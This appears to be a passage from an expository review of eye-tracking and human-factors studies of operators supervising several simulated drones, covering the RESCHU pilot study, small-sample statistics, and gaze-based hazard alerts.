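Peters and colleagues split each mission into searches and everything else. A search began when the operator clicked "ENGAGE" and ended when he submitted a location for the target. By their sample counts, the newcomer spent about eight minutes searching and the expert a little over seven, or 78% and 70% of their sessions. Searching is a required task, so each man's utilisation was at least that high, even before counting any re-planning. Several earlier studies had found that performance declines above 70% utilisation. Both men were at or above that level, and the newcomer had only four vehicles.

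The table shows how each man divided his gaze. Its row for the three control panels is what remains after the other areas.

| Area | Newcomer, searching | Newcomer, otherwise | Expert, searching | Expert, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search window | 89.7% | 11.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| Map | 4.2% | 50.9% | 1.0% | 43.9% |
| Message window | 1.9% | 22.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Three control panels | 0.2% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 34.0% |
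| Elsewhere | 4.0% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 9.8% |

Both men mostly watched the search window during searches, which is expected because they had to look at the picture to find a target. The columns for the rest of the mission are less predictable, but they cover only two and a quarter minutes for the newcomer and about three for the expert.

The expert's figures agree with the sums in the paper's text. For example, the search and message windows together took 87.4% of his gaze during searches, which is 78.3 plus 9.1. For his gaze outside searches, the text gives a total of 81.1% for the map, the scheduling panel and the unclassified parts of the screen. Subtracting 43.9 for the map and 9.8 for the unclassified parts leaves 27.4% for the scheduling panel, more than for any other area except the map. Yet the paper suggests making that panel smaller because neither man looked at it very often.

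This is right for the newcomer, who hardly looked at the panel. The expert looked at it for roughly 50 seconds outside searches, and it took up about a tenth of his gaze over the whole mission. He was also the one with eight arrival times to track. Shrinking the panel based on these records might make the display worse for the operators with the most vehicles.

The newcomer's figures contain a smaller discrepancy. His overall shares imply that he spent about 74% of the session searching, but the sample counts give 78%. This does not change the general pattern, but it makes differences of a few percentage points less reliable. Data quality is another reason for caution about such differences, since the tracker rated 95% of the newcomer's samples as accurate but only 86% of the expert's.

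The expert looked away from the search window more often during searches than the newcomer did. Peters and colleagues suggest that this could be an individual difference or a sign of higher workload, because an operator with eight vehicles feels pressure to check on the others. The workload explanation only partly fits the table. If he was worried about the other aircraft, he might be expected to look at the map, where hazards appear, but he gave it 1.0% of his gaze during searches, compared with the newcomer's 4.2%. Most of his extra looks went to the message window, which shows the description of the target, so he may have been rereading that description. The 4.9% that went to the control panels fits the workload explanation better, since the panels include the arrival times.

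The paper doesn't report how many targets each man found or how much damage his vehicles took, so it doesn't show which way of looking worked better.

### From one fixation to the next

The share of fixations on each area doesn't show the order in which an operator looked at them. Two operators could each make half their fixations on the map and half elsewhere, but switch at different rates. An operator with a 50% chance of switching after each fixation makes an average of two fixations in a row on the map, while one with a 5% chance makes 20. The second operator could go much longer without seeing a new message.

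A table of transition probabilities tells the two apart. Peters and colleagues made one for each man's searches and another for the rest of his mission. An invented table for a search, with only two areas, could look like this:

| Current fixation | Next in search window | Next elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In search window | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each row adds up to 1. An operator whose gaze follows these probabilities makes an average of 1/0.05 = 20 fixations in the search window before looking away, then 1/0.60, or about 1.7, fixations elsewhere before returning. In the long run, 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%, of the operator's fixations are in the search window.

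The real tables showed a similar pattern. During searches, both men kept their gaze in the search window and soon returned to it when they looked away. Outside searches, they favoured the map but moved their gaze among the areas much more evenly. The expert was slightly more likely to shift his gaze to and from the scheduling panel and the unclassified parts of the screen, especially during searches.

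These calculations ignore every fixation before the current one, a simplification called the one-step Markov assumption in the paper. This can produce wrong probabilities. Suppose an operator makes 40 fixations in the search window, 20 just after reading a message and 20 just after checking the map. He goes back to finish reading the message in eight of the first 20 cases and in none of the other 20. The true chances of moving to the message window are then 0.4 and 0, but a one-step table records 8/40 = 0.2 for both.

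Peters and colleagues note that the assumption is valid in certain circumstances and recommend exploring it further, but they do not test it on their own data. With RESCHU's six areas and one category for everything else, a full table has 49 probabilities, some of which rest on very few looks. The paper's diagrams leave out any area that the gaze left fewer than five times, but even with five, a single look changes an estimate by 0.2.

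The paper also mentions comparing the tables using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, but omits the results. Readers have to judge from the diagrams how similar the two men were.

### Resizing the windows

The finding that the text was too small is based on direct observation and on what all four men said. The other proposals are conjectures, and Peters and colleagues word them that way.

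The main suggestion is to size the windows according to how much people look at them. In the simple version, the designer permanently enlarges the windows that get a lot of attention and shrinks the others. In the dynamic version, the search window expands and the map and scheduling panel shrink when the operator starts a search, and all three return to their normal sizes when it ends.

Participants complained in the questionnaire that the map was too big, but the two men with usable eye-tracking records looked at it more than at anything else when they were not searching. Shrinking the map only during searches would address the complaint and keep the map large when operators use it most.

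Still, the time people spend looking at something is a poor measure of how much space it needs. The re-plan panel, the only control for avoiding hazards, got 1.4% of the newcomer's gaze over the whole mission. A strictly proportional layout would give it 1.4% of the screen, on a display whose text was already too small. People may also look at a window for a long time because it is badly designed. The search window was cramped and tedious to pan, which probably made searches longer, so operators might spend less time looking at a better one.

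Dynamic resizing could also make new hazards easier to miss, because they keep appearing during searches, when the map would be small. Searches took up at least 70% of both sessions, and both men already looked at the map very little during them. Much of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from problems that operators had not noticed, so a faster search might not be worth the added risk unless the display also had a good alert.

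Peters and colleagues suggest testing whether operators find the display more usable when its windows resize. That would not be enough, because an operator can like a large, clear camera image while an aircraft flies into a hazard he never saw. A useful experiment would have the same people use both fixed and resizing windows, and compare targets found, damage, and time taken to notice new hazards.

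### A two-state model of the operator

The other proposal is a model of how people use the display. The operator is in one of two states, "search" or "nonsearch", and each state has its own table of transition probabilities describing how the gaze moves. To simulate an operator, a program would draw fixations from the nonsearch table until the operator clicks "ENGAGE", then from the search table until he submits a location, and then switch back.

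The idea has some appeal because a single table for the whole mission would average two quite different habits and describe neither. The software can also determine the current state from the operator's clicks instead of inferring it from his eyes.

But the model leaves out what is happening on the screen. The simulated operator is as likely to look at the map when a hazard has just appeared there as when nothing has changed. The model also treats the map as one area, so it doesn't distinguish between looking at an aircraft in danger and looking at one that needs nothing. Peters and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest adding the time spent looking at each vehicle. They also propose methods for inferring the operator's states from the data instead of fixing them in advance. The current "nonsearch" state, for instance, includes both an operator who has finished reading the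 schedule and one who is looking for hazards.

The paper does not test the model's predictions. Testing them would require fitting the tables to some operators' gaze and then predicting where others look. The paper points to this gap with the question of whether people in general behave like its two participants.

### Later work

Gaze on displays with several panels has since been recorded on a much larger scale. In *Dashboard Vision*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 60 people to predict where people look on dashboards. Each person viewed 36 dashboards, and the study used 1,216 different dashboards in all. This is far better evidence about how layout affects gaze than two men using one display. But viewing a dashboard is a different task from supervising vehicles, so the results may not apply to an operator who has to decide when to leave a search and check for hazards.

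*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) is closer to the subject of the pilot study. It assesses interactive decision support based on eye tracking in a simulated drone system. Such support need not resize any windows, though. For instance, a cue could point out a neglected area while leaving everything else where the operator expects it.

Peters went on to work on the timing of the operator's tasks. His 2017 dissertation, *Coordination Strategies for Human Supervisory Control of Robotic Teams*, includes the pilot study as its second chapter and then covers software that decides the order in which an operator should handle images. A later chapter presents a method for planning the aircraft's routes and the operator's schedule together, so that the operator has neither too much nor too little to do and aircraft do not circle while they wait. No window layout can prevent this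 waiting, because when two aircraft arrive at the same moment, the operator still has to do two searches, one after the other.

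## What very small samples can and cannot show

Peters and colleagues collected four usability scores for RESCHU: 21.4, 71.4, 32.1 and 71.4 out of 100. From these they speculated that the interface would probably score below 67, the average for interfaces in general. Four scores are few enough to work through by hand, so they are a good test of how much a study this small can support.

The mean of the scores is 49.1. Their standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean, is about 26. Dividing it by the square root of the number of people gives a standard error of about 13, a measure of how uncertain the mean is. For four people, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean:

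49.1 ± 3.18 × 13.1 = 7.5 to 90.7

If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean. This interval runs from scores for a nearly unusable interface to scores for an excellent one, and 67 is well inside it. The speculation may be right, but the scores hardly support it. Peters and colleagues left out confidence intervals because they considered them uninformative for so few people. But a reader who sees only the mean could easily take it for a below-average result, and the interval would prevent that.

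Adding participants would narrow the interval, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the standard deviation stayed at 26, it would take 29 people to bring the interval within 10 points on either side of the mean. The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the display. These four were all men who worked in science or engineering, and the interval does not account for how they might differ from other users.

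### Six ways to split four people

The two men who supervised eight vehicles gave the interface an average score of 71.4, and the two who supervised four gave it 26.8. The paper describes the first pair's scores as "significantly higher" but reports no statistical test.

A permutation test suits a sample this small because it needs few assumptions. Suppose the number of vehicles had no effect on the scores. Each man would then have given the same score with either fleet, and the difference between the groups would depend only on who happened to be in which. Four people can be split into two pairs in six ways:

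| Men given eight vehicles | Their mean minus the other two men's mean |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (the actual split) | +44.6 |
| 2 and 3 | +5.4 |
| 3 and 4 | +5.4 |
| 1 and 2 | −5.4 |
| 1 and 4 | −5.4 |
| 1 and 3 | −44.6 |

The actual split produced the largest difference of the six. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, in a one-sided test for higher scores with eight vehicles. A two-sided test also counts the equally large difference in the opposite direction, −44.6, and gives 1/3. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Comparing two scores with two others can never produce a p-value that low, even if one pair is all 100s and the other all 0s. Three against three allows 20 splits, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. Four against four allows 70, so the lowest possible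 two-sided p-value is about 0.029.

The more familiar t-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.014 for the same four scores. It compares the difference between the groups with the spread within them, which is tiny here because participants 2 and 4 happened to get identical scores. If participant 2 had scored 50, the t-test would have given 0.11, while the permutation test would still have given 1/6. The t-test also assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, and four scores are too few to check that.

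### Problems that more people would not solve

Even a real difference between the two pairs could come from experience with RESCHU instead of the number of vehicles. These two possible causes are confounded, meaning they vary together, because both newcomers supervised four vehicles and both experienced users supervised eight. Statistical adjustment therefore cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of vehicle number.

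Researchers normally guard against confounding by assigning people to groups at random, but this is unreliable with four people. If two of them are experienced, a random split into two equal groups has a one-in-three chance of putting both in the same group. With 20 people, ten of them experienced, the chance that all ten end up in the same group is about 1 in 92,000. In a small study, it is better to put one experienced person in each group deliberately, or to have everyone try both fleet sizes, with half starting on the larger.

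Larger studies can still have confounding built into the task. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a university research group for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an experiment by Panganiban and Matthews in which people supervised either three or six simulated aircraft. The six-aircraft version also had 14 hazards instead of eight, and its targets expired sooner. If people did worse with six aircraft, the cause could have been the extra aircraft, the extra hazards or the time pressure, and adding participants would not show which.

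Selective data loss, like the loss of data from the two men who squinted and leaned in, causes a similar problem. If six of ten operators read a message in 4 seconds, and the other four lean in because they struggle with the small text and take 8, the true average is 5.6 seconds. If the tracker loses everyone who leans in, the recorded average is 4. Testing 1,000 people on the same display would narrow the confidence interval, but the recorded average would still be 4 seconds.

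When records are missing, researchers can still work out the range of possible results. Both men with complete records looked at the map more than anywhere else when they were not searching, so two, three or four of the four participants did. It also helps to explain missing records where readers will look for the explanation. The pilot study's methods section attributes them to "experimental error", and only the discussion mentions the squinting. Someone who read only the methods might assume that the tracker had failed at random.

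### Thousands of samples from two people

Although the study had few participants, the eye tracker logged 37,606 samples for participant 3 and 37,088 for participant 4. Outside searches, 50.9% of participant 3's 8,103 samples were on the map, compared with 43.9% of participant 4's 11,001. If every sample were independent, the standard error of this seven-point difference would be only 0.7 points. The difference would then be nearly ten times its standard error, far beyond any usual threshold for significance.

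Peters and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it is an easy mistake. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication, which means treating related measurements as though they were independent. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found that 12% of the papers had the problem and another 36% may have had it.

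Gaze samples are related in several ways. At 60 samples a second, a fixation of 300 milliseconds produces 18 samples of the same look. Peters and colleagues replaced the positions within each fixation with their average, so those 18 samples all have the same position. Consecutive fixations are often in the same window. Every sample in a record also comes from one man, with his own eyesight and habits, on a single ten-minute mission.

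A standard formula shows how much the last of these matters. Take n people with m samples each, and let ρ be the correlation between samples from the same person:

effective number of observations = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between samples from the same person is only 0.1, the pilot study's 74,694 samples carry about as much information as 20 independent observations. Collecting more samples from the same two men would add almost nothing, because the effective number of observations cannot exceed n/ρ, where n is the number of people. A third person would raise this limit from 20 to 30.

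The right way to count observations depends on the question. Jordan (2018) warns in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* that treating related data as independent can lead researchers to apply their conclusions to the wrong population. Participant 3's record is good evidence of how he divided his gaze during that mission, but it is only a single case when the question is how newcomers in general use the display.

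Researchers may resist this way of counting when their hypothesis is about the repeated measurements. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, give the example of treatments applied to pregnant rodents, where the mothers are the genuine replicates. Eye-tracking researchers face much the same problem when they study fixations but assign displays to people. They can reduce each person's record to one figure, such as the share of gaze on the map, and compare people, or they can use a multilevel model, which estimates the variation within and between people separately. With only two people, though, neither method gives much information about the variation between people.

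### How many people a study needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05. By convention, a medium effect is half a standard deviation, which would be 13 points if usability scores had a standard deviation of 26. To compare two separate groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

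2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² = 62.7

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The exact answer is slightly higher, 64 per group or 128 in all, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the data. Halving the effect would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

If everyone tries both versions, each person's scores can be compared with their own, which removes most of the effect of differences between people. The study then needs only 34 people, provided that scores on the two versions correlate at 0.5. However, people learn from the first version, or tire of the task, before they reach the second.

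With two people in each group, a t-test would detect the same medium effect about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% false alarm rate when there is no effect. To be significant, the difference between the groups has to exceed 4.3 standard errors. If the standard deviation within each group were 26 points on a 100-point scale, the difference would have to exceed 112 points, which is impossible. A study this small can therefore reach significance only when the participants within each group are unusually alike. Significant results from very small studies also tend to exaggerate the effect, since small differences rarely pass the test.

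The experiments on fan-out had between 12 and 64 participants. An experiment in which 12 people each try both versions of a display has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium effect. It can reliably detect only a large effect, of about nine-tenths of a standard deviation.

### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

A small study will often find no significant difference even where there is one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reporting a non-significant result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. There may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have had too few people, or too much variation, to detect one.

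Cummings and Mitchell found no significant difference in unnoticed waiting between versions of their software. With only three people per version, however, their test could easily have missed a large difference.

An equivalence test checks directly whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Lakens (2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, preferably before collecting data. One test then checks whether the data rule out an increase of at least that size, and the other does the same for a decrease. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between a decrease and an increase of that size.

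Suppose a company wants to know whether moving from four vehicles to eight leaves workload practically unchanged, and decides that 10 points on the NASA-TLX is the smallest change that matters. In each of three invented studies, the group with eight vehicles rates its workload 3 points higher, and the standard deviation is 20:

| People per group | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Change of 10 points or more ruled out? |
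|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −11 to 17 | No | No |
| 90 | −2 to 8 | No | Yes |
| 800 | 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes |

The first two studies both find "no significant difference", but only the second justifies treating the fleets as equivalent, because the first is compatible with an increase of 17 points. The third finds a real difference, but it is too small to matter by the company's standard.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on lower back pain, where the smallest important change is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale because that is when patients say they feel slightly better. For an operator's reaction to a hazard, the limit could be based on how many seconds an aircraft has left to turn away.

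The choice of test matters when a company wants permission to give each operator more vehicles. If the company only has to show no statistically significant decline in safety, a small and noisy study gives it the best chance of passing. The same study would probably fail an equivalence test, giving the company a reason to recruit more participants.

### Students, pilots and training

A large sample can still consist of the wrong people. ASSURE's review covered about 100 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Of the 91 it classified by method, 76 tested people on a system, nearly always a simulated one, and only four were field studies or demonstrations. None of the field studies included flights on missions like those companies plan.

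Participants were often students. ASSURE found only two studies that mentioned experience with unmanned vehicles or robots. Most participants had neither piloting experience nor the US certificate for flying small drones. Even the military personnel in these studies generally weren't pilots. Of the 61 studies that reported gender, 36 had more men than women and four were balanced.

The fifteen students in *Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* (2017) are a typical group. They came from one computer science department, were aged 17 to 25 and had never used a drone simulator or taken part in rescue work. Most had played online video games. Each signed up for a 45-minute slot that covered the introduction, training and experiment.

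Professional pilots may not be better participants than students. Industry experts told ASSURE that future supervisors of delivery drones might have some training but only a high-school education. Bass, Amey and colleagues (2022), in *Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft*, also conclude that the qualities such a supervisor needs remain unclear. Students may be suitable for testing which of two displays makes a hazard easier to notice. They are a weaker basis for estimating how many vehicles an employee can supervise, because an employee has months of practice but also has to stay alert through whole shifts. Gamers also complicate the results, since ASSURE found that they usually perform better with several vehicles and report less workload.

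Research on training could show how far results from beginners apply to practised operators, but ASSURE found little of it. In one study, people who had skipped practice with the trackball found targets as quickly as those who had practised. This is another null result, and its value depends on how small a delay the study could have detected.

Combining small studies would be one way to make up for the shortage of participants if the studies measured the same things. *Measures of Attention in Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Multi-Vehicle Supervision* (2022) found 17 different measures of how people allocate and control attention, most of them based on eye tracking, in 16 studies. Results from different measures are hard to combine, even when each study is sound.

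### What a pilot study is good for

A pilot study with four people can still be worth running, because finding a fault takes far fewer people than estimating an average. If a fault affects half of all users, the chance that at least one of four will run into it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. All four men in the RESCHU study said the text was too small. If fewer than 47% of similar users had that complaint, all four people in a sample would make it less than 5% of the time. The designers therefore had good reason to enlarge the text without waiting for a bigger study.

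A test with four people has only a 34% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in ten. Even if none of the four had complained about the text, it could have been too small for about half of all users.

Pilot studies also reveal faults in the experiment itself. This one lost half its gaze records because the display text was small, so a larger study with the same display would have wasted many people's time. The remaining records can still suggest hypotheses for a larger study to test, for example that supervising more vehicles makes an operator look away from a search more often.

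A good pilot report gives each person's results separately, along with their relevant experience and how they were assigned to a group. It accounts for everyone who started and explains every missing record. The RESCHU paper does much of this. It reports all four scores and how many of each man's gaze samples were accurate, but it doesn't explain how the men were assigned to four or eight vehicles. Setting a standard in advance would also have helped, such as requiring the tracker to record nine out of ten people properly before the main study begins.

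Researchers often want to use a pilot study to decide how many people the main study needs, but four people are too few to do this reliably. These scores are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 15 to 50, the maximum possible on a 100-point scale. To detect a 13-point difference, a study would need 22 people per group if the standard deviation were 15 and about 150 if it were 40. The pilot's 44.6-point difference is an even worse guide, because it would suggest that a handful of people is enough. It is safer to take the standard deviation from larger studies of similar displays and to base the target difference on what would matter to an operator.

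## Using eye movements to predict missed events and alert the operator

Researchers usually analyse gaze after a mission has ended, which is too late to help an operator who missed something. An eye tracker can also send its data to the display software while the operator is working. The software already detects when an aircraft is heading for a hazard. If the gaze data show that the operator has not looked at that part of the map, the software can point out the hazard while there is still time to turn the aircraft.

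Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on this idea for several years and built their alerts in RESCHU, the search simulator from the pilot study.

### From fixations to situation awareness

In *Single operator, multiple robots*, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) proposed a theoretical model that uses eye movements to account for an operator's situation awareness. Gaze is recorded continuously, unlike answers to SAGAT probes, so a model based on it could in principle track awareness as it changes.

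Operators' awareness changes a lot during a mission because they keep having to leave the map and come back to it. *Situation awareness recovery* is the process of rebuilding one's picture of a task after an interruption. In *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton studied an interruption that is part of the job. Their participants steered several unmanned aircraft around hazards, and in one condition they had to complete an extra task each time an aircraft reached its target. Participants showed characteristic patterns of fixations as they caught up with the map afterwards. An operator in RESCHU has to catch up with the map after every camera search.

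Coyne and Sibley (2015), in *Impact of Task Load and Gaze on Situation Awareness*, tested the link between gaze and awareness with 20 people, who each completed two 20-minute drone missions. The experimenters set three levels of load by changing how often events needed a response. At each level, the simulation paused and scattered the aircraft and targets at random across the map, and participants tried to put them back where they had been. Under high load, participants were significantly worse at this and had spent significantly less time looking at the map.

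Coyne and Sibley suggest that gaze may therefore be a useful predictor of awareness. That is possible, but the extra events could have reduced looking at the map and awareness separately, the first because people had to look elsewhere to deal with the events and the second because they had more to keep in mind. A stricter test would keep the load constant and check whether people who looked at the map less also knew less about it.

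Researchers can also ask operators a question and treat their gaze as the answer. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*, researchers asked pilots controlling several drones where their drones were during the task, and measured how quickly the pilots' gaze responded. A quick look at the right place after such a question is better evidence that the pilot knows where a drone is than an ordinary fixation, which may only show that something drew the pilot's attention.

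### A running prediction of damage

In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) tried to predict whether an aircraft would fly into a hazard because the operator did not turn it away. They started from fan-out, which gives a single number for a whole system. Their model uses similar quantities to predict, during the mission, whether the operator will deal with a particular hazard in time.

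Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explain how three of the times in fan-out became inputs to the model:

| Time in fan-out | Input to the model |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time between the aircraft's path first crossing a hazard and the aircraft reaching it |
| Waiting because the operator has not noticed | Time the operator takes to look at the objects involved |
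| Waiting in a queue | Number of fixations on objects that have nothing to do with the danger |

The software recalculates the probability of damage every half second. When it passes a threshold, the yellow hazard circle flashes blue.

Suppose an aircraft will reach a hazard in 40 seconds. After ten seconds, the operator has looked only at other aircraft, and the predicted probability of missing the hazard has risen but is still below the threshold. The operator makes a dozen more irrelevant fixations over the next five seconds, the probability passes the threshold, and the hazard flashes. If the operator had glanced at the aircraft early on, the probability might have stayed too low to trigger the cue.

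The word "overload" in the model's name is a little misleading, because the model predicts that the operator will fail to respond, whatever the reason. Breslow and colleagues counted damage to the aircraft as the sign of overload, but an operator who has almost nothing to do and is staring at the wrong aircraft would produce much the same inputs as one who is overwhelmed.

According to Breslow and colleagues, the model also worked well on variants of the original task. When they used it to trigger cues, the damage rate was half that of a control condition without cues. This is a large benefit, but the comparison does not show how much the eye tracker contributed. The software could have flashed every hazard as soon as an aircraft's path crossed it, without using eye-movement data.

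### Wrong cues and early cues

Gartenberg and colleagues ran that comparison after a first experiment on what happens when cues are wrong. In their version of RESCHU, five aircraft flew among 18 hazards, and every four seconds one hazard jumped to a new position. Operators avoided hazards by adding waypoints to an aircraft's route or giving it a new target. Hazards could not appear within about 50 pixels of an aircraft, and aircraft moved at 5.2 pixels a second, so operators had nearly ten seconds to respond. However, the map accepted no commands during a camera search, so an operator who saw a cue while searching had to finish the search first.

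In the first experiment, the same model timed the cues for all 22 students in the analysis. The dangerous hazard flashed for one group, and a random hazard flashed for the other. Aircraft suffered damage 1.9 times on average with the accurate cues and 4.0 times with the random ones. The students looked at 61% of the accurate cues but only 25% of the random ones. Once they had looked at a real danger, students with accurate cues resolved it 97% of the time, compared with 87% for those with random cues.

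Random cues can pull attention away from the real danger, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of good cues with the harm done by random ones.

The second experiment is more informative about gaze. Some of the 45 students got the model's cues, and the others got a cue as soon as an aircraft's path crossed a hazard. On average, the immediate cues appeared 41 seconds before possible contact and the model's cues appeared 27 seconds before.

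Damage averaged 2.7 instances with immediate cues and 3.8 with the model's gaze-based cues. Gartenberg and colleagues describe performance as the same because the difference was not significant, but the experiment does not establish that the two systems are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, based on their figures, is roughly −1 to 3, so the gaze-based cues could have prevented about one instance of damage on average or allowed about three more.

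The students failed in different ways with the two kinds of cue. Those with immediate cues more often looked at the danger, turned to something else and did not come back in time. The paper calls these delay errors and attributes them to forgetting or poor planning. Turning away was often sensible, because the 41 seconds available usually left time to finish another job first. Students with the model's cues acted faster once they had looked (after 5.5 seconds instead of 7.3), but they tended more often never to look. The evidence for this second difference is weaker (p = 0.07).

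Gartenberg and colleagues suggest combining an early cue, to keep people from overlooking the hazard, with a late one, to remind those who have put off dealing with it. They did not test the combination. They also expect experienced operators to make fewer delay errors than students, because experienced operators know better how much time they have.

If damage is the only concern, these results give a designer no reason to buy an eye tracker. The gaze-based system might still interrupt people less, because an operator who deals with a hazard promptly may never see a cue. Gartenberg and colleagues did not report how many cues each group saw or how annoying people found them, so their experiment cannot show whether the system had this advantage.

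Students who received the model's accurate cues had 1.9 instances of damage in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second, although both experiments used the same simulator and procedure and drew students from the same university. That difference is almost as large as the one between accurate and random cues. Groups this small can differ a lot by chance, so a single experiment gives only a rough idea of how much damage any cue prevents.

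### Which measures hold up

The Navy's alerts depend on whether the operator has looked at a particular danger. Other researchers try to estimate an operator's overall workload from eye-tracking data, perhaps to move tasks to a colleague when it gets too high. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of this approach. The studies' results are less consistent than the review's favourable conclusion suggests.

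Pupil size has the best record. In a study by Coyne and colleagues, the pupils of 19 student pilots and flight officers widened when the workload rose. Singh and colleagues found the same in 14 volunteers, according to the review's table, but according to its text the volunteers' pupils shrank. The table is more consistent with the other studies.

How long people look at one spot is a less reliable sign. Fixations became shorter under higher workload in Singh's study but did not change significantly in Coyne's. One reason may be that tasks require different kinds of looking. An operator with too many messages might skim them all, while one with a difficult camera image might stare at it.

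Researchers have several ways to measure how widely the gaze is spread. One is stationary gaze entropy, which is calculated from the share p of gaze that each area receives:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

If four areas each get a quarter of the gaze, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four areas. If one area gets 85% and the others 5% each, it is about 0.85 bits. Like the shares, entropy does not depend on the order of the looks. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* instead measures how unpredictable the shifts between areas are.

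Devlin, Brown and colleagues studied 60 student naval aviators while their workload changed at different speeds, in *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*. The most consistent predictor of performance was stationary gaze entropy, a measure of how spread out a person's gaze is, and people whose gaze was more spread out performed worse. But Moacdieh and colleagues, also in the review, found that 21 students spread their gaze more widely when workload was low and concentrated it when workload was high. Coyne's study found no significant change in spread.

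These results can all be true, because workload and performance are different. They would still cause problems for an alert that treated a scattered gaze as a sign of overload. If Moacdieh's finding is typical, such an alert would go off most often when the operator had little to do.

No single way of scanning a display seems to be best. Devlin and Riggs, whose ten-student study is in the review, identified five scanning patterns, and the four best performers each used a different one. Mumaw and Billman note that even in airliners, researchers have validated only a few scan patterns, for a small set of readings on the main flight display.

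Combining measures can give better results. Monfort and colleagues used pupil size, the spread and regularity of gaze, and reaction time to classify the workload of 20 people with 78% accuracy. But they classified one-minute intervals, and a RESCHU aircraft can run into a new hazard in 15 seconds. A minute may be fast enough for deciding whether to give someone another drone, but it is too slow for warning them about a particular hazard. Singh's classifier, which also used heart and brain signals, reached 75% accuracy at best, and dropped significantly in a test closer to real use.

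The review's quality scores are a poor guide to which of these studies to trust. Each score adds points for the population and study design to points for how often the search terms appear in the title, abstract and keywords. One study got 33 of its 38 points from the search terms. All 26 studies got full marks for design, including one with a single pilot.

### Other causes of the same signal

Even a measure that responds reliably to workload in the laboratory can respond to other things as well:

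| Signal | Common interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wider pupils | More mental effort | A darker image or dimmer room |
| Longer fixations | A harder decision | Small text, a poor image, fatigue, a slow-moving symbol |
| Few looks at an area | Neglect | Nothing has changed there, or the same information appears elsewhere |
| Widely spread gaze | Losing track of the task | More vehicles, or related information in distant windows |

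A bright camera image can hide the effect of a difficult search on the pupils, and a dark one can exaggerate it. Experimenters can check how much of the change in pupil size is due to light by showing the same sequence of images to people who have no task. In a working control room, they would need to record the brightness of the screen and the room continuously and allow for both.

Layout causes a similar problem for fixations. Suppose one display puts each aircraft's fuel level next to its symbol and another puts all fuel levels in a table on the far side of the screen. The second display produces more fixations and a more scattered gaze, even if the operators are equally busy and know the same things. A threshold based on the first display would be wrong for the second, and could also become wrong after a software update that moves a window.

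Alerts about specific events avoid some of these difficulties because they do not depend on interpreting a particular person's pupil size, such as 3.4 millimetres. They still require knowing which areas contain the information and assuming that a look at the right area is some evidence that the operator noticed it.

### A decision aid for mission commanders

Jei and colleagues tested an event-based aid in a much larger control room. In *Eyes on the Mission*, each participant played a mission commander protecting a convoy moving through hostile territory. Three simulated crew members used semi-autonomous drones to look for missile sites ahead of the convoy. The commander had three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. They could stop or reroute the convoy, reassign drones or call in a surveillance aircraft.

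An eye tracker sat in front of the main map. If something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds, the software added a cue. Depending on the event, the cue was a message below the map, a status label that turned red, or a red box blinking on the timeline.

Jei and colleagues recruited 25 people with an average age of 22, mostly students with military training. Participants completed a tutorial and had to pass a practice mission. Each then completed one mission with the aid and one without it, in an order that varied between participants. The experimenters did not tell anyone which mission had the aid. Twice in each mission, they took participants away to do another task, then brought them back at a point that required a decision.

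Half of the performance score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on the time taken and 15% on reporting air strikes that came too late. Scores were significantly higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but the improvement was clear only among people who did the unaided mission first. Those who started with the aid performed about equally well in both missions.

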